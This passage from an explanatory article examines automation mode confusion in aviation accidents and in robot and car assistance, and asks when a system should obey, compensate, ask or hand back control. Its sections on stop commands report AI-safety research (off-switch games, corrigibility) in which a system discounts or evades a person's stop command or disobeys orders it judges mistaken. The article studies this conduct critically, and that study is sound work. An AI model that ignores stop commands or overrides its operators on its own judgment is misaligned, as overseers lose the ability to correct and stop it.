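Unlike Norman, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments. It named over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Both explanations can be true. Better monitoring would have revealed the bank and the falling speed, and an autopilot that announced how much correction it was using would have given the captain a reason to monitor. But such an announcement might not have been enough, since the crew had other warnings, including the first officer's remark about the speed,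 and were still looking mainly at the engine.

When automation compensates perfectly up to a limit, the operator can't see the problem until the automation hands over all of it at once. If the help faded gradually, the operator could learn how large the problem is. Norman later applied the same reasoning to cars that drive themselves but need a driver ready to take over. He argued that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because the people supervising it come to expect it to work.

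### When pilot and autopilot trim against each other

An autopilot corrects whatever pushes the aircraft away from its target. If the pilot is the one pushing, it may correct that too.

On 26 April 1994, another China Airlines aircraft, an Airbus A300, was approaching Nagoya when the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around lever. According to the 1996 report by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, the thrust increased and the aircraft rose above its descent path. The crew then engaged the autopilot while go-around mode was still active, and the first officer pushed the control column forward to get back down.

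The autopilot was in go-around mode, which is meant to make the aircraft climb. As the first officer pushed the control column forward, the autopilot moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, from 5.3 degrees nose-up to 12.3, close to its limit. His push moved the elevators, the smaller surfaces behind the stabiliser, to bring the nose down. For a time the two effects roughly cancelled out, so the aircraft's path gave little sign of how far out of balance the controls were.

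The autopilot was already off when the speed fell far enough to trigger an automatic stall protection, which increased the thrust and pushed the nose up. The captain took over and decided to abandon the landing. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

The captain noticed that go-around mode was active and told the first officer to disengage it. According to the commission, the pilots did not understand well enough how to change the mode or what would happen if they tried to override the autopilot by force. In most modes a hard push on the column would have disconnected the autopilot, but not in go-around mode. The crew also had no direct warning that the stabiliser was so far out of position. In 1993 Airbus had offered airlines a modification that would have let a push disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode as well, but this aircraft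 did not yet have it.

Airlines had already had a warning in February 1991, when the crew of an Interflug Airbus A310 abandoned a landing in Moscow with the autopilot in go-around mode. They pushed the control column forward because the nose was too high, and the autopilot countered by trimming the stabiliser nose-up. The stabiliser was still trimmed that way when the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft pitched up almost vertically and stalled several times. The crew recovered and everyone survived.

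In both cases, the pilots saw only the combined result of two opposing efforts and could not tell how large each one was. The autopilot compensated for their push as it would have for a shift in the load, without inferring their intent.

### When an assistant misreads the goal

An assistant that does infer the operator's goal can get into the same kind of fight if it infers the wrong one. Many robot arms with shared control blend the two commands in a weighted average:

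movement = (1 − α) × user's command + α × robot's command

Here α is the robot's share of control. Suppose α is 0.6 and the user pushes left at strength 1 towards a cup. The robot has inferred that the user wants a bowl on the right, so it commands a movement to the right at strength 1. The arm moves right at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The user has to push at a strength above 1.5 to move it left.

The user's next action can mislead both the assistant and the user. A user who wanted the cup but gives up and lets the arm go right produces the same input as one who wanted the bowl and was content with the help, so the assistant may treat that input as confirmation. A user who pushes harder and finally gets the cup may conclude that the joystick is weak. The assistance would have created this false belief, which is the same one that made the woman in the earlier example push too hard. If the assistant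 later corrected for the belief, it would be compensating for something it had caused.

An open conflict at least gives the operator feedback. In the driving simulator study described earlier, people reported feeling less in control when the automation resisted their steering, so they had noticed the opposition. A blend that leans only slightly towards the wrong goal may give less feedback, because the user can cancel it with a little extra effort and never find out that the assistant inferred the wrong goal.

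### A function the pilots had not been told about

The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents are relevant here because the crews had to respond to automatic compensation, and in the first accident nobody had told the crew that it existed. The automation was not compensating for a pilot's mistake in either accident.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the air. Boeing added software called MCAS, which compensated by moving the stabiliser to push the nose down, so that the MAX would handle like its predecessors. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. As long as the software worked as intended, pilots could fly the MAX using their mental model of the older 737s.

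On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 showed the nose much higher than it was. MCAS relied on that single sensor and repeatedly moved the stabiliser nose-down. According to the final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, the captain countered it with the trim switches on his control wheel more than 20 times. Each time, the nose came back up and MCAS activated again a few seconds later. He then gave control to the first officer, apparently without explaining how much trimming the aircraft had needed. The first officer trimmed less, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

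The captain had been compensating for the automation, and his success hid the size of the problem from his colleague. In Norman's imaginary flight, by contrast, the human pilot remarks on having to correct more and more. A heavy workload and several simultaneous warnings may explain why the captain did not do the same.

The pilots had no beliefs about MCAS, so they could only interpret its effects as something else. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had faced the same fault and did not know about MCAS either. They switched off the electric trim, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. A crew could therefore stop the effect without knowing its cause, but only after recognising it as a trim problem.

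Boeing and the FAA told airlines about the hazard in November 2018. Four months later, a similar sensor failure led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157 people. That crew did switch off the electric trim to stop the compensation, as they had been told to do. But by then the aircraft was flying fast and trimmed nose-down, and they could not move the stabiliser back by hand.

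## Choosing between obeying, compensating, telling and handing back control

The Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the compensation and still could not save the aircraft, so cutting the automation out is not always safe. An assistant that suspects a false belief about itself has several other options. In the "33" example, the autopilot is in vertical-speed mode and the pilot may think it is in angle mode:

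| Response | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Obey | Descends at 3,300 feet per minute |
| Compensate silently | Descends at 3.3 degrees and displays nothing about it |
| Compensate and announce | Descends at 3.3 degrees and displays that it has changed the entry |
| Ask | Holds its altitude and asks which descent the pilot wants |
| Hand back control | Disconnects and leaves the pilot to fly |

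The best choice depends on how sure the assistant is that the pilot's belief is false, how much harm a wrong guess would do, and how much time is left. It also depends on whether the pilot can undo the action and whether the belief will matter again.

### Comparing the expected losses

The losses here are invented. Suppose that interrupting the pilot costs 1, obeying a mistaken entry costs 1,000, and overriding a genuine request for a steep descent costs 20. If the assistant asks, there is a 5% chance that the pilot doesn't answer in time, and the assistant then flies the gentle path. Pilots who do answer say correctly what they want. The earlier calculation gave an 85.1% probability that the pilot wants the gentle descent, 14.9% that the pilot wants the steep one, and 81% that the pilot is wrong about the mode. The expected losses are then:

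- obeying: 0.851 × 1,000 = 851
- compensating silently: 0.149 × 20 ≈ 3, plus 0.81 × *L*
- asking: 1 + 0.05 × 0.149 × 20 ≈ 1.15

*L* is the expected later loss from an uncorrected false belief. Suppose a pilot who keeps the belief has a 1% chance of someday entering "33" in an aircraft without the assistant and not noticing the result. *L* is then 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and the expected loss from silent compensation is about 11. Asking also leaves some beliefs uncorrected, because some pilots don't answer, but this adds only about 0.4 to the expected loss from asking.

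Obeying is worse than asking even if a mistaken descent is only one and a half times as bad as an interruption. The case against silent compensation is less robust, because it would be better than asking if *L* were zero and the penalty for overriding a genuine request were below about 7.

Being surer of the pilot's mistake does not by itself justify compensating silently. An assistant that was certain of both the goal and the false belief would lose *L* by compensating silently and 1 + 0.05*L* by asking. It would lose less by compensating silently only if *L* were below about 1.05, which means the false belief would have to be nearly harmless from then on.

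With the same numbers, the system would also ask far too often. Asking is better than obeying whenever the probability of a mistaken entry is above about 0.2%, and at that level 499 of every 500 questions would be unnecessary. Pilots would soon confirm without reading. If that habit raised the true penalty for each question to 10, the threshold would rise to about 1.1%.

An assistant could learn from experience when to ask. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI chooses between acting and asking, and learned rewards give it a reason to ask. But an assistant would learn little from a thousand uneventful descents about one that crashes into a mountain, so designers would still have to set the penalty for a crash.

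### When there is no time to ask

Announcing a change takes less of the pilot's attention than asking a question, because the pilot doesn't have to reply. Suppose announcing carries a penalty of 0.5, and nine in ten pilots take in the message. Even if everyone who wanted the steep descent read it too late, the total penalty for compensating and announcing would be 0.5 + 3 = 3.5, plus about 0.08*L*. This is better than compensating silently if *L* is more than about 0.7.

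With plenty of time, asking still has the lower expected loss, at 1.15. But if a share *q* of questions went unanswered, the expected loss from asking would be about 1 + 3*q*, plus any loss from the delay. Leaving *L* aside, compensating and announcing becomes the better choice once *q* exceeds about 83%. If the delay itself adds 1, the threshold falls to about 50%. A busy crew close to the ground could easily leave half of such questions unanswered.

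The assistant can make waiting for the pilot's answer less harmful by starting with the action that is easier to undo. For example, it could begin a gentle descent while it asks, since the pilot can still steepen it a few seconds later. If it began a steep descent near a mountain, a pilot who wanted a gentle one might not be able to recover.

Handing back control leaves the decision to the pilot, but also leaves the pilot's belief about the mode uncorrected. If there is a 5% chance that nobody takes over, and the loss would then be 1,000, the expected loss from handing back is at least 50. Handing back makes most sense when the pilot is ready to fly and the assistant either has no good estimate of what the pilot wants or may be faulty.

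### When the operator is right and the system is wrong

All of these calculations assume that the assistant is right about its own mode. On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw and slid on the water. Rogers (1999), in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, a report for the Air Line Pilots Association, explains that the aircraft's software treated it as on the ground only when there was weight on both main wheels. There was too little weight on them, so the software locked out reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran out of runway.

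An assistant that trusted this software would have wrongly diagnosed mode confusion. The pilots asked for reverse thrust, which makes sense only if they believed the aircraft had landed. They were right, but the software recorded the aircraft as still flying.

The remedy is to treat the system's own state, *m*, as a third unknown:

P(*g*, *b*, *m* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *g*, *b*, *m*) × P(*g*, *b*, *m*)

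Suppose that the software wrongly treats a landed aircraft as airborne once in 10,000 landings, and that pilots call for reverse thrust in the air once in 100,000. When a pilot calls for reverse thrust and the software treats the aircraft as airborne, the odds are ten to one that the software is wrong. The assistant should therefore look for other evidence, such as the height above the runway, but the odds alone don't settle what to do, because reverse thrust in the air can be disastrous. Airbus later changed the software so that weight on one wheel is enough to extend the speed brakes slightly, which presses the aircraft onto the runway.

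Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, expresses the same difficulty as a formula for industrial control systems. Leaving out cyberattacks and sabotage, the difference between what the system observes and what the operator observes is:

difference = sensor fault − human error

A disagreement of a given size could therefore come entirely from the sensor or entirely from the person.

A system can also be wrong when nobody has given it a command. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began to send false values. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the flight control computers compared the three units' readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If one reading jumped, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. They could not handle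 two jumps 1.2 seconds apart, and pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw most of the people who weren't wearing seat belts against the ceiling and injured at least 119 people on board.

The ATSB found no other case of this flaw affecting the flight path in more than 28 million flight hours, and the manufacturer's reviews, simulations and tests had all missed it. A failure that rare and that hard to detect is hard to include in an assistant's model of itself.

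### Limits that a pilot can or cannot override

Airliners already override their pilots in some situations, without estimating what the pilots believe. The flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads in which an aircraft can fly safely. Fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers process the pilot's inputs, can protect this envelope in two ways. Airbus uses hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed while the protection is working. Boeing uses soft limits, an approach that the aviation magazine Airways sums up as "command, don't constrain". Soft limits warn the pilot and make the controls heavier, but the pilot can exceed them with enough force.

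Hard limits are most useful when a crew suddenly learns that there is a mountain ahead, because the pilot can pull the stick all the way back without worrying about stalling or breaking the aircraft. Rogers's committee flew simulated escapes from terrain in an Airbus A330 and a Boeing 777. The pilots reached their targets faster and more consistently in the Airbus, and needed no special training to do so.

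A hard limit also works whatever the pilot believes. Airbus describes its limits as a barrier for crews who have lost awareness of the situation and are making inappropriate inputs. They protect against a stall even when the pilot is wrong about the mode, but no such limit would have stopped the descent at Strasbourg, because that descent was well within what the aircraft could safely fly.

Airbus (2023) reports that loss-of-control accidents are 89% lower for the latest generations of aircraft with envelope protection. But its examples of such aircraft include the Boeing 777 and 787, so the figure can't show that hard limits are better than soft ones. Newer aircraft also differ from older ones in many other ways.

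The best argument for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. Airbus limits the load on the aircraft to 2.5 g, or two and a half times its weight, while regulations require the structure to withstand at least 1.5 times that load. A pilot about to hit a mountain might risk some damage to use that margin. Aviation Today (1999) gives the example of the China Airlines 747 that rolled and dived over the Pacific, whose crew pulled well over 2.5 g to recover. Airbus replies that its protections would have prevented the roll.

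Rogers gives a military example that is harder to answer. The F-16 had hard limits, and its designers had not predicted a kind of deep stall that pilots later met in flight. The limits denied pilots the control they needed to recover, so they could only eject. The designers later added a manual override. Faulty sensors are another reason to allow an override. Rogers reports that lightning had welded both angle sensors in place on some aircraft and caused false stall warnings. A pilot who can't override protection that relies on those sensors may be unable to slow down enough to land.

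The flight tests showed no distinct advantage for either design when pilots simply applied a set manoeuvre. The committee still preferred soft limits, which Rogers calls a subjective judgement. The committee represented pilots, who have an interest in keeping their authority. It suggested hard limits with an override switch as an alternative. An industry safety recommendation on SKYbrary's *SE040* page allows either hard or soft limits.

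If an override takes effort, the system has some evidence that it is deliberate, since a pilot probably wouldn't overcome a heavy control force by accident. But effort doesn't show that the pilot's belief about the system is true. The first officer at Nagoya pushed hard against the autopilot because he did not understand how it would respond.

Both kinds of limit are more predictable than an assistant that changes "33" when a mistake seems likely, because a pilot can learn where a fixed limit is but can't see the probability that determines the assistant's response. Operators still have to trust a fixed limit to make full use of it. Airbus recommended pulling the stick fully back to escape terrain, but Rogers found that no US airline flying these aircraft had adopted the procedure, because none thought it prudent.

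### Commands to stop

An operator is most likely to need a stop command when something is wrong with the system. If the system can ignore the command whenever it classifies the operator as mistaken about it, that classification depends on the same records and software that may have failed.

A group of papers on AI safety examines when a system would have reason to obey. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that wants to benefit a person but is unsure what that person wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. If *U* is the action's value to the person and π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows it, the robot's incentive to wait is:

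Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

E is the average over the robot's uncertainty, and switching off is worth 0. Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. A person who always decides correctly would allow the action only if it is good, so waiting is worth 6 on average, and Δ is 6 − 2 = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a person's decision is never worse than acting at once.

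But if the person decides correctly only with probability *p*, waiting is worth 10*p* − 4, so the robot waits only if *p* is above 0.6. A robot that was 95% sure the action was good would wait only if *p* was above 0.95. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot waits only if it rates the person's decision as more reliable than its own.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this result in some cases. They argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But an assistant that suspects mode confusion has the same reason to discount an adult pilot. They model people as making mistakes mostly when little is at stake, which gives the pilot some protection. A second-order model would remove that protection, since a pilot with a false belief can be wrong however much is at stake. An assistant that modelled its operator's beliefs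 more realistically could therefore find more reasons to ignore the off switch.

A stop command is also evidence that the system has made a mistake. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an AI that cares about human preferences would treat a shutdown request as a credible warning, and that many such AIs would then prefer to shut down. This helps only if the AI finds the warning credible, and an AI that has already concluded that the operator is confused can attribute any warning to that confusion.

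*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns what a person wants from that person's orders. It proves that if the robot's model is correct and the person sometimes gives bad orders, the ideal robot does better on average by sometimes disobeying. A robot that always obeys can never do better than the person's own decisions.

The result changes when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In the simulations, such a robot obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, if a driver keeps slowing down because a passenger feels sick, a car whose model includes only speed and safety might treat each press of the brake as a mistake. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model did much less harm and made the robot more obedient.

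Milli and colleagues also tested a robot that checked its own model. It obeyed the first ten orders, whatever they were, and calculated how often its model would have chosen the same actions. If the two matched too rarely, the robot kept obeying. This improved its results when its model was incomplete and otherwise made them little worse. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err towards obedience.

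Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a check like this can fail along with the rest of the system. If the software confuses two orders, the check may record perfect predictions of the operator while the software does the wrong thing every time.

In Carey's main example, a system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth +2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a sign error in its program makes it calculate the −50 outcome as +54. The faulty system always prefers the risky action, so the −50 outcome happens in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of cases and contributes −2.5 to the average. The other cases are worth at most 2 each, so the average is negative whatever the person orders.

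A stop button that the system treats as evidence changes nothing, because the faulty system still calculates a higher value for the risky action than for stopping. If separate code forces the system to stop, the person can order the safe action and press the button whenever the system disobeys. This strategy has a value of 1 in the 90% of cases where the system works and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9.

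Carey therefore recommends a small, simple stop module whose code engineers can verify, and which works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. This is not a complete solution, because in another version of the game the faulty system avoids the situation in which the person can press the button. Designers have to make sure that the system has no incentive to do this, and Carey found that several simple ways of adjusting its rewards failed. An autopilot with a fixed set of modes is less likely to get around its disconnect button than a system that makes its own plans.

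A filter that ignores mistaken stop commands can do more harm than obeying every command, even if it rarely ignores a genuine one. Suppose that 90 of every 100 stop commands come from confused operators and obeying each of these does 1 unit of harm, while ignoring one of the ten genuine commands does 1,000. Obeying every command does 90 units of harm. A filter that ignored 95% of the mistaken commands, but also 1% of the genuine ones, would do an average of 4.5 + 100 = 104.5. The filter would probably do even more harm in practice, because it is most likely to fail when the system's information about its own state is wrong, which is also when operators have a genuine reason to stop it.

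### When the assistant knows something the operator doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

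| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for approval and can't describe the code, the person's best policy is to allow it only on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair do better if the AI runs the older code without asking and waits only with the newer code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The pair's best policy therefore sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational person, only because that person lacks a fact.

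The AI could also tell the person which code it has. The person would then allow only the two matching combinations, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, and the AI would never need to bypass the person. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. They also warn that limited communication can make an AI defer less.

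In the "33" example, too, the pilot knows the goal but not which mode the autopilot is in. An autopilot that displays "3,300 feet per minute" and waits gives the pilot the missing information without having to infer the goal.

### Stopping when nobody is ready to take over

The strongest argument against always obeying a stop command is that obeying can cause a disaster. The captain of China Airlines flight 006 was entitled to disconnect the autopilot, but he did not know how much of the thrust imbalance it was correcting. A driver reading in a Level 3 car could accidentally bump a control and switch off the automation at 70 mph with nobody watching the road.

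The problem should be smaller at Level 2, because UN rules (published on EUR-Lex) let drivers disengage from driving only at higher levels of automation. But some of the Gothenburg drivers let go of the wheel at Level 2.

Engineers can answer much of this objection by defining what "stop" does. A car can immediately give up its route and chosen speed but keep steering in its lane as it slows down, until the driver takes the wheel. International rules for Level 3 automated lane keeping already combine the two principles. The driver can override the system at any time, and the car must be able to stop itself if the driver does not respond to a request to take over.

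Such a car needs to detect whether someone is steering, which it can do by measuring the force on the wheel, but it doesn't need to infer what the driver believes. This rule is much safer than one that ignores commands from confused drivers, because the car controls only how it stops, and an outsider can check the force measurement afterwards.

Some stop commands must still cut off everything. On Qantas 72, the software that was supposed to keep the aircraft stable failed, and on the 737 MAX the crews needed to stop the compensation. The Boeing 777 has a guarded switch that turns off its main flight control computers, and Rogers notes that Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft had no equally direct way to do this. A guard or a second press makes an accidental cut-off less likely without letting the software block the command.

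Designers can also make sudden handovers rarer. Airbus (2023) describes an autopilot, introduced on the A350, that can compensate for system and sensor failures and remain in control. On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected and left a surprised crew to fly. An autopilot that stays on avoids such a handover, but it also compensates for a problem that the crew may need to know about.

When there is more time, a third party can settle the dispute. Wen suggests a human from outside the human–AI system. A supervisor at a chemical plant might have minutes to consult one, but a pilot near the ground does not, so cockpit designers have to decide in advance whether the pilot or the automation has final authority.

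### Whether to wait until the belief causes trouble

An assistant that has detected a false belief also has to decide when to correct it. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a household robot should stay silent about a false belief until the belief blocks what the person is doing. In one example, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot does nothing until he looks for the apple and can't find it, then fetches it from the refrigerator.

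Zhang and colleagues tested this rule in simulated homes. Their system, MindClaw, keeps one table of where objects are and another of where each person thinks they are:

| | Stepped in at the right time when needed | Stayed silent when not needed | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindClaw | 35.7% | 99.9% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 99.5% | 3.8% |
| OneThinker | 0% | 100% | 0% |

OneThinker, a video reasoning model, got a perfect score for silence by never doing anything, so a high score for silence is easy to get and means little by itself. MindClaw did much better than the others but still missed nearly two-thirds of the cases where someone needed help. Without its table of beliefs, it completed no tasks. Newer models may do better.

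The rule has advantages because people hold many false beliefs that never matter, and a robot that corrected all of them would be hard to tolerate. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, uses a different standard. A simulated user sends a paragraph containing one piece of misinformation without asking for anything, and the assistant is supposed to correct it. That standard suits a written conversation, where reading a correction takes a few seconds, much better than it would suit a pilot on final approach.

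The MindHelper rule is poorly suited to false beliefs about the assistant itself, for three reasons. David's mistake concerns one apple, while a pilot who misunderstands the descent window may act on the mistake on every flight. The first visible sign of trouble may also come too late, as it did at Strasbourg. Finally, fetching the apple shows David that he was wrong, but an assistant that compensates for a false belief about itself keeps that belief from blocking the task, so the rule would never require the assistant to correct it.

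A better rule for these beliefs would compare the harm of interrupting now with the expected harm of waiting for a quieter moment. Suppose an interruption does 10 units of harm on final approach and 1 after landing, and acting on the false belief would do 1,000. The expected harm of waiting is then 1 plus 1,000 times the probability that the belief causes that harm before landing. The assistant should therefore speak up at once if that probability is above 0.9% and otherwise wait until the aircraft is on the ground. Under the MindHelper rule, a pilot whose false belief had caused no trouble by then would leave the aircraft still holding it.

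## Telling the operator what the system is doing

As Degani's cruise control showed, an operator who has lost track of the active mode needs a different remedy from one who misunderstands how the modes work. These are the main remedies and the beliefs they correct:

| Remedy | False beliefs it can correct | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler mode logic | What a mode does, what will change it | Which mode is active now |
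| Mode display | Which mode is active now | What the label means |
| Alert at an indirect mode change | That the mode is still the same | Why it changed |
| Movement that reveals the inferred goal | What the system is trying to do | How the system works |
| Explanation | Why the system acted, or can't act | Anything the operator doesn't think to ask about |
| Training | How the modes work, which functions exist | Which mode is active now |

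Trippe and Mauro suggest improving training, displays and coordination with air traffic control together. They also found that crews can recover without returning to manual flying, so a message that only identifies the right mode may be enough.

### Making the belief true

The most lasting remedy is to change the machine so that the operator's belief becomes correct. In the survey by Mueller and colleagues, most owners of each of the four makes thought that lane centring stayed on when they steered within the lane. Tesla and GM could have made this true by changing their software to work like Ford's and Nissan's, and drivers would not have had to notice, read or remember anything. Rushby's repair of the MD-88 autopilot similarly removed one of the four situations that a pilot had to tell apart.

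This remedy doesn't help a driver who wrongly thinks they switched lane centring on. It can also mislead people who learned the old rule correctly. After a software update, a Tesla owner who relied on steering to turn lane centring off would find that it stayed on when they steered.

### What a dashboard can teach

In *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers' understanding of driving control*, Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) compared 45 dashboards for partial automation. Each dashboard combined one of three pictures of speed control, one of five pictures of steering assistance, and one of three ways of handling the rule that drivers must hold the wheel. The 1,080 participants, who had all driven with both speed control and steering assistance, each saw one dashboard online. They answered questions about who was controlling the car and whether they had to hold the wheel.

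The pictures of speed control and steering assistance made no significant difference. People disagreed about who was steering, whichever picture they saw. Over 18% thought the driver was doing all the steering and about 16% thought the car was, although the driver and the car share it.

Without a hands-on display, 82.5% of people knew they had to hold the wheel. An icon raised this to 87.8%, and an icon with the words "Keep hands on steering wheel" raised it to about 94%.

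Everyone had already been told in the questionnaire's introduction to keep their hands on the wheel, so the display may have worked mainly as a reminder. All 45 dashboards also had the same two small symbols for the active functions, so the study compared styles of picture and can't show whether a mode display is better than none. Participants also didn't have to notice a change of mode, which is what pilots most often fail to do.

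Names and short instructions may help too. Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, showed 37 employees of Germany's federal road research institute videos of dashboards for seven systems. Nineteen employees saw descriptive system names, such as "Assisted Mode hands-off", and most of the systems also displayed a reminder such as "Please supervise and correct". The other 18 saw advertising-style names, such as "Pilot Cruise", and no reminders.

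The first group answered 73% of the questions about their own role correctly, compared with 50% in the second group. The advantage was especially clear for the hands-off Level 2 system. The groups' answers did not differ significantly on which activities, such as watching a film, the driver could do meanwhile. The study can't separate the effect of the names from that of the reminders, and the advertising names were in English, a foreign language for the participants.

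In both studies, people learned most from text about what the driver has to do. Neither study tested them while they were driving.

### Alerts when the mode changes by itself

A mode display can't help an operator who doesn't look at it after a change. Nikolic and Sarter (2005), in *Beyond Automation Surprises*, studied how pilots in a simulator dealt with disturbances to their flight path. Some features of the cockpit's feedback made the pilots slower to detect a disturbance, and the delay made the disturbance more severe. The pilots rarely worked out the cause, because they had gaps in their knowledge and little time.

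An alert at the moment of an indirect mode change would help operators notice the change sooner, but it would not fill gaps in their knowledge of what the modes do. A pilot who thinks HOLD means that the autothrottle is holding the speed will still think so even if a chime accompanies the label.

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* recommends giving clear notice of every mode change but interrupting people as little as possible, because a forceful interruption does more harm when it is misleading. It ranks displays by assertiveness, from showing information neutrally, through highlighting and recommending, to stopping the user's work or taking control. The recommendations come from a review of 120 articles and feedback from 21 practitioners. Their effect on mode confusion is still unknown.

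A pilot who is concentrating on something else may miss an ordinary alert. *"Automation Surprise" in Aviation* (Dehais, Peysakhovich and colleagues, 2015) addresses how to help pilots while the surprise is happening. A related technique, the cognitive countermeasure, is used for people who control unmanned vehicles. The display briefly removes the information the operator is concentrating on and shows an explicit message in its place.

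On Air Inter 148, such a display could have replaced the runway alignment with the rate of descent for a second or two, which the crew would have found hard to miss. But a crew close to the ground may need the alignment at that moment, so the technique suits only rare and serious conflicts.

### Movement that shows the inferred goal

People who steer a robot arm are already watching it, so its motion can convey information. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user reaching for a tissue with a cup beside it. The robot correctly infers that the user wants the tissue and helps by moving straight towards it. But a straight path to the tissue looks much like a straight path to the cup, so the user can't tell whether it is safe to let go of the joystick.

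A legible movement is one that shows which goal the robot has inferred. Liu and colleagues score each possible movement *a* by comparing the inferred goal with the alternative that is easiest to confuse with it:

legibility(*a*) = log P(*a* | user wants the tissue) − log P(*a* | user wants the cup)

The probabilities come from the same kind of model that the robot uses to infer the goal from the joystick. The robot then chooses the movement with the highest value of:

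λ × legibility(*a*) − distance left to the tissue

Here λ sets how much legibility matters compared with speed. Suppose a straight movement has probability 0.20 if the user wants the tissue and 0.19 if the user wants the cup. Its legibility is log(0.20/0.19), or about 0.05. A movement that curves away from the cup has probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05, so its legibility is log 3, or about 1.10. If λ is 1 and the curve leaves the arm half a unit further from the tissue, the curved movement scores 1.05 − 0.5 = 0.55 higher than the straight one. If λ is 0, the robot always goes straight.

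In the first test, 20 people steered a dot on a screen towards one of two targets in almost the same direction. The researchers paused each attempt halfway and asked which target the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance, people answered correctly 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. This rose to 96% with medium legibility and 99% with high legibility.

In the second test, 15 people used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. With legible movement, they used the joystick 27% less and rated the robot's behaviour more intuitive (8.3 out of 10, compared with 5.1). Each reach took 12% longer, about 11 seconds rather than 10. In the first test, some people found the most legible setting too assertive.

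These results don't show that people would notice if the robot inferred the wrong goal. The participants knew their own goal, so anyone who just assumed that the robot had inferred it correctly would be right whenever it had. Liu and colleagues did not test cases where the robot was confident but wrong, and they warn that users could find such an error harder to ignore.

It could also be hard to correct. As the robot becomes more confident and gets closer to its target, the user's share of control falls from 60% to as little as 20%. At 20%, a user in the screen test who pushed the opposite way could not have turned the dot around until the robot's confidence fell.

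### Stating the smallest difference that matters

An explanation can correct beliefs that no movement could show, but a complete description of an autopilot would fill a manual. Model reconciliation is a way of choosing what to explain. The system compares its own model with an estimate of the user's model, then looks for the smallest set of corrections, *E*, that leads the user to the right prediction:

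prediction(user's model + *E*) = prediction(system's model)

Take a driver who has just steered away from a truck in a car whose lane centring switches off when the driver steers:

| | System's model | Driver's model |
|---|---|---|
| Lane centring now | Off | On |
| Effect of steering on lane centring | Turns it off | Leaves it on |
| Speed control now | On | On |
| Sensor that finds the lane markings | Camera | Radar |

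If the driver only needs to predict the next ten seconds, correcting the driver's belief in the first row is enough. To predict what will happen at the next truck, the driver also needs the second row corrected. The driver is wrong about the sensor too, but correcting that would change neither prediction, so the system should leave it out.

The difficulty is estimating the user's model. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, avoid most of it by waiting for a question. Their robot is an arm on a wheelchair, for people with severe motor impairments. If the user asks why it can't grasp the greenish cup, the question itself implies that the user expects it to be able to. A language model then searches for the mismatch in four steps:

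1. Check whether the robot's database includes this kind of object.
2. Check whether the robot can in fact do the action now, in which case there is nothing to correct.
3. Check whether the robot has located the object in the room.
4. Check whether a precondition is missing. For example, the robot must be holding a bottle before it can pour. If no precondition is blocking the action, the robot explains that nobody has trained it to do this.

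The robot gives the first mismatch as its explanation. The user can then disagree, for example by replying, "But the microwave is open!" In that case the robot changes its own record, because its cameras may have been wrong.

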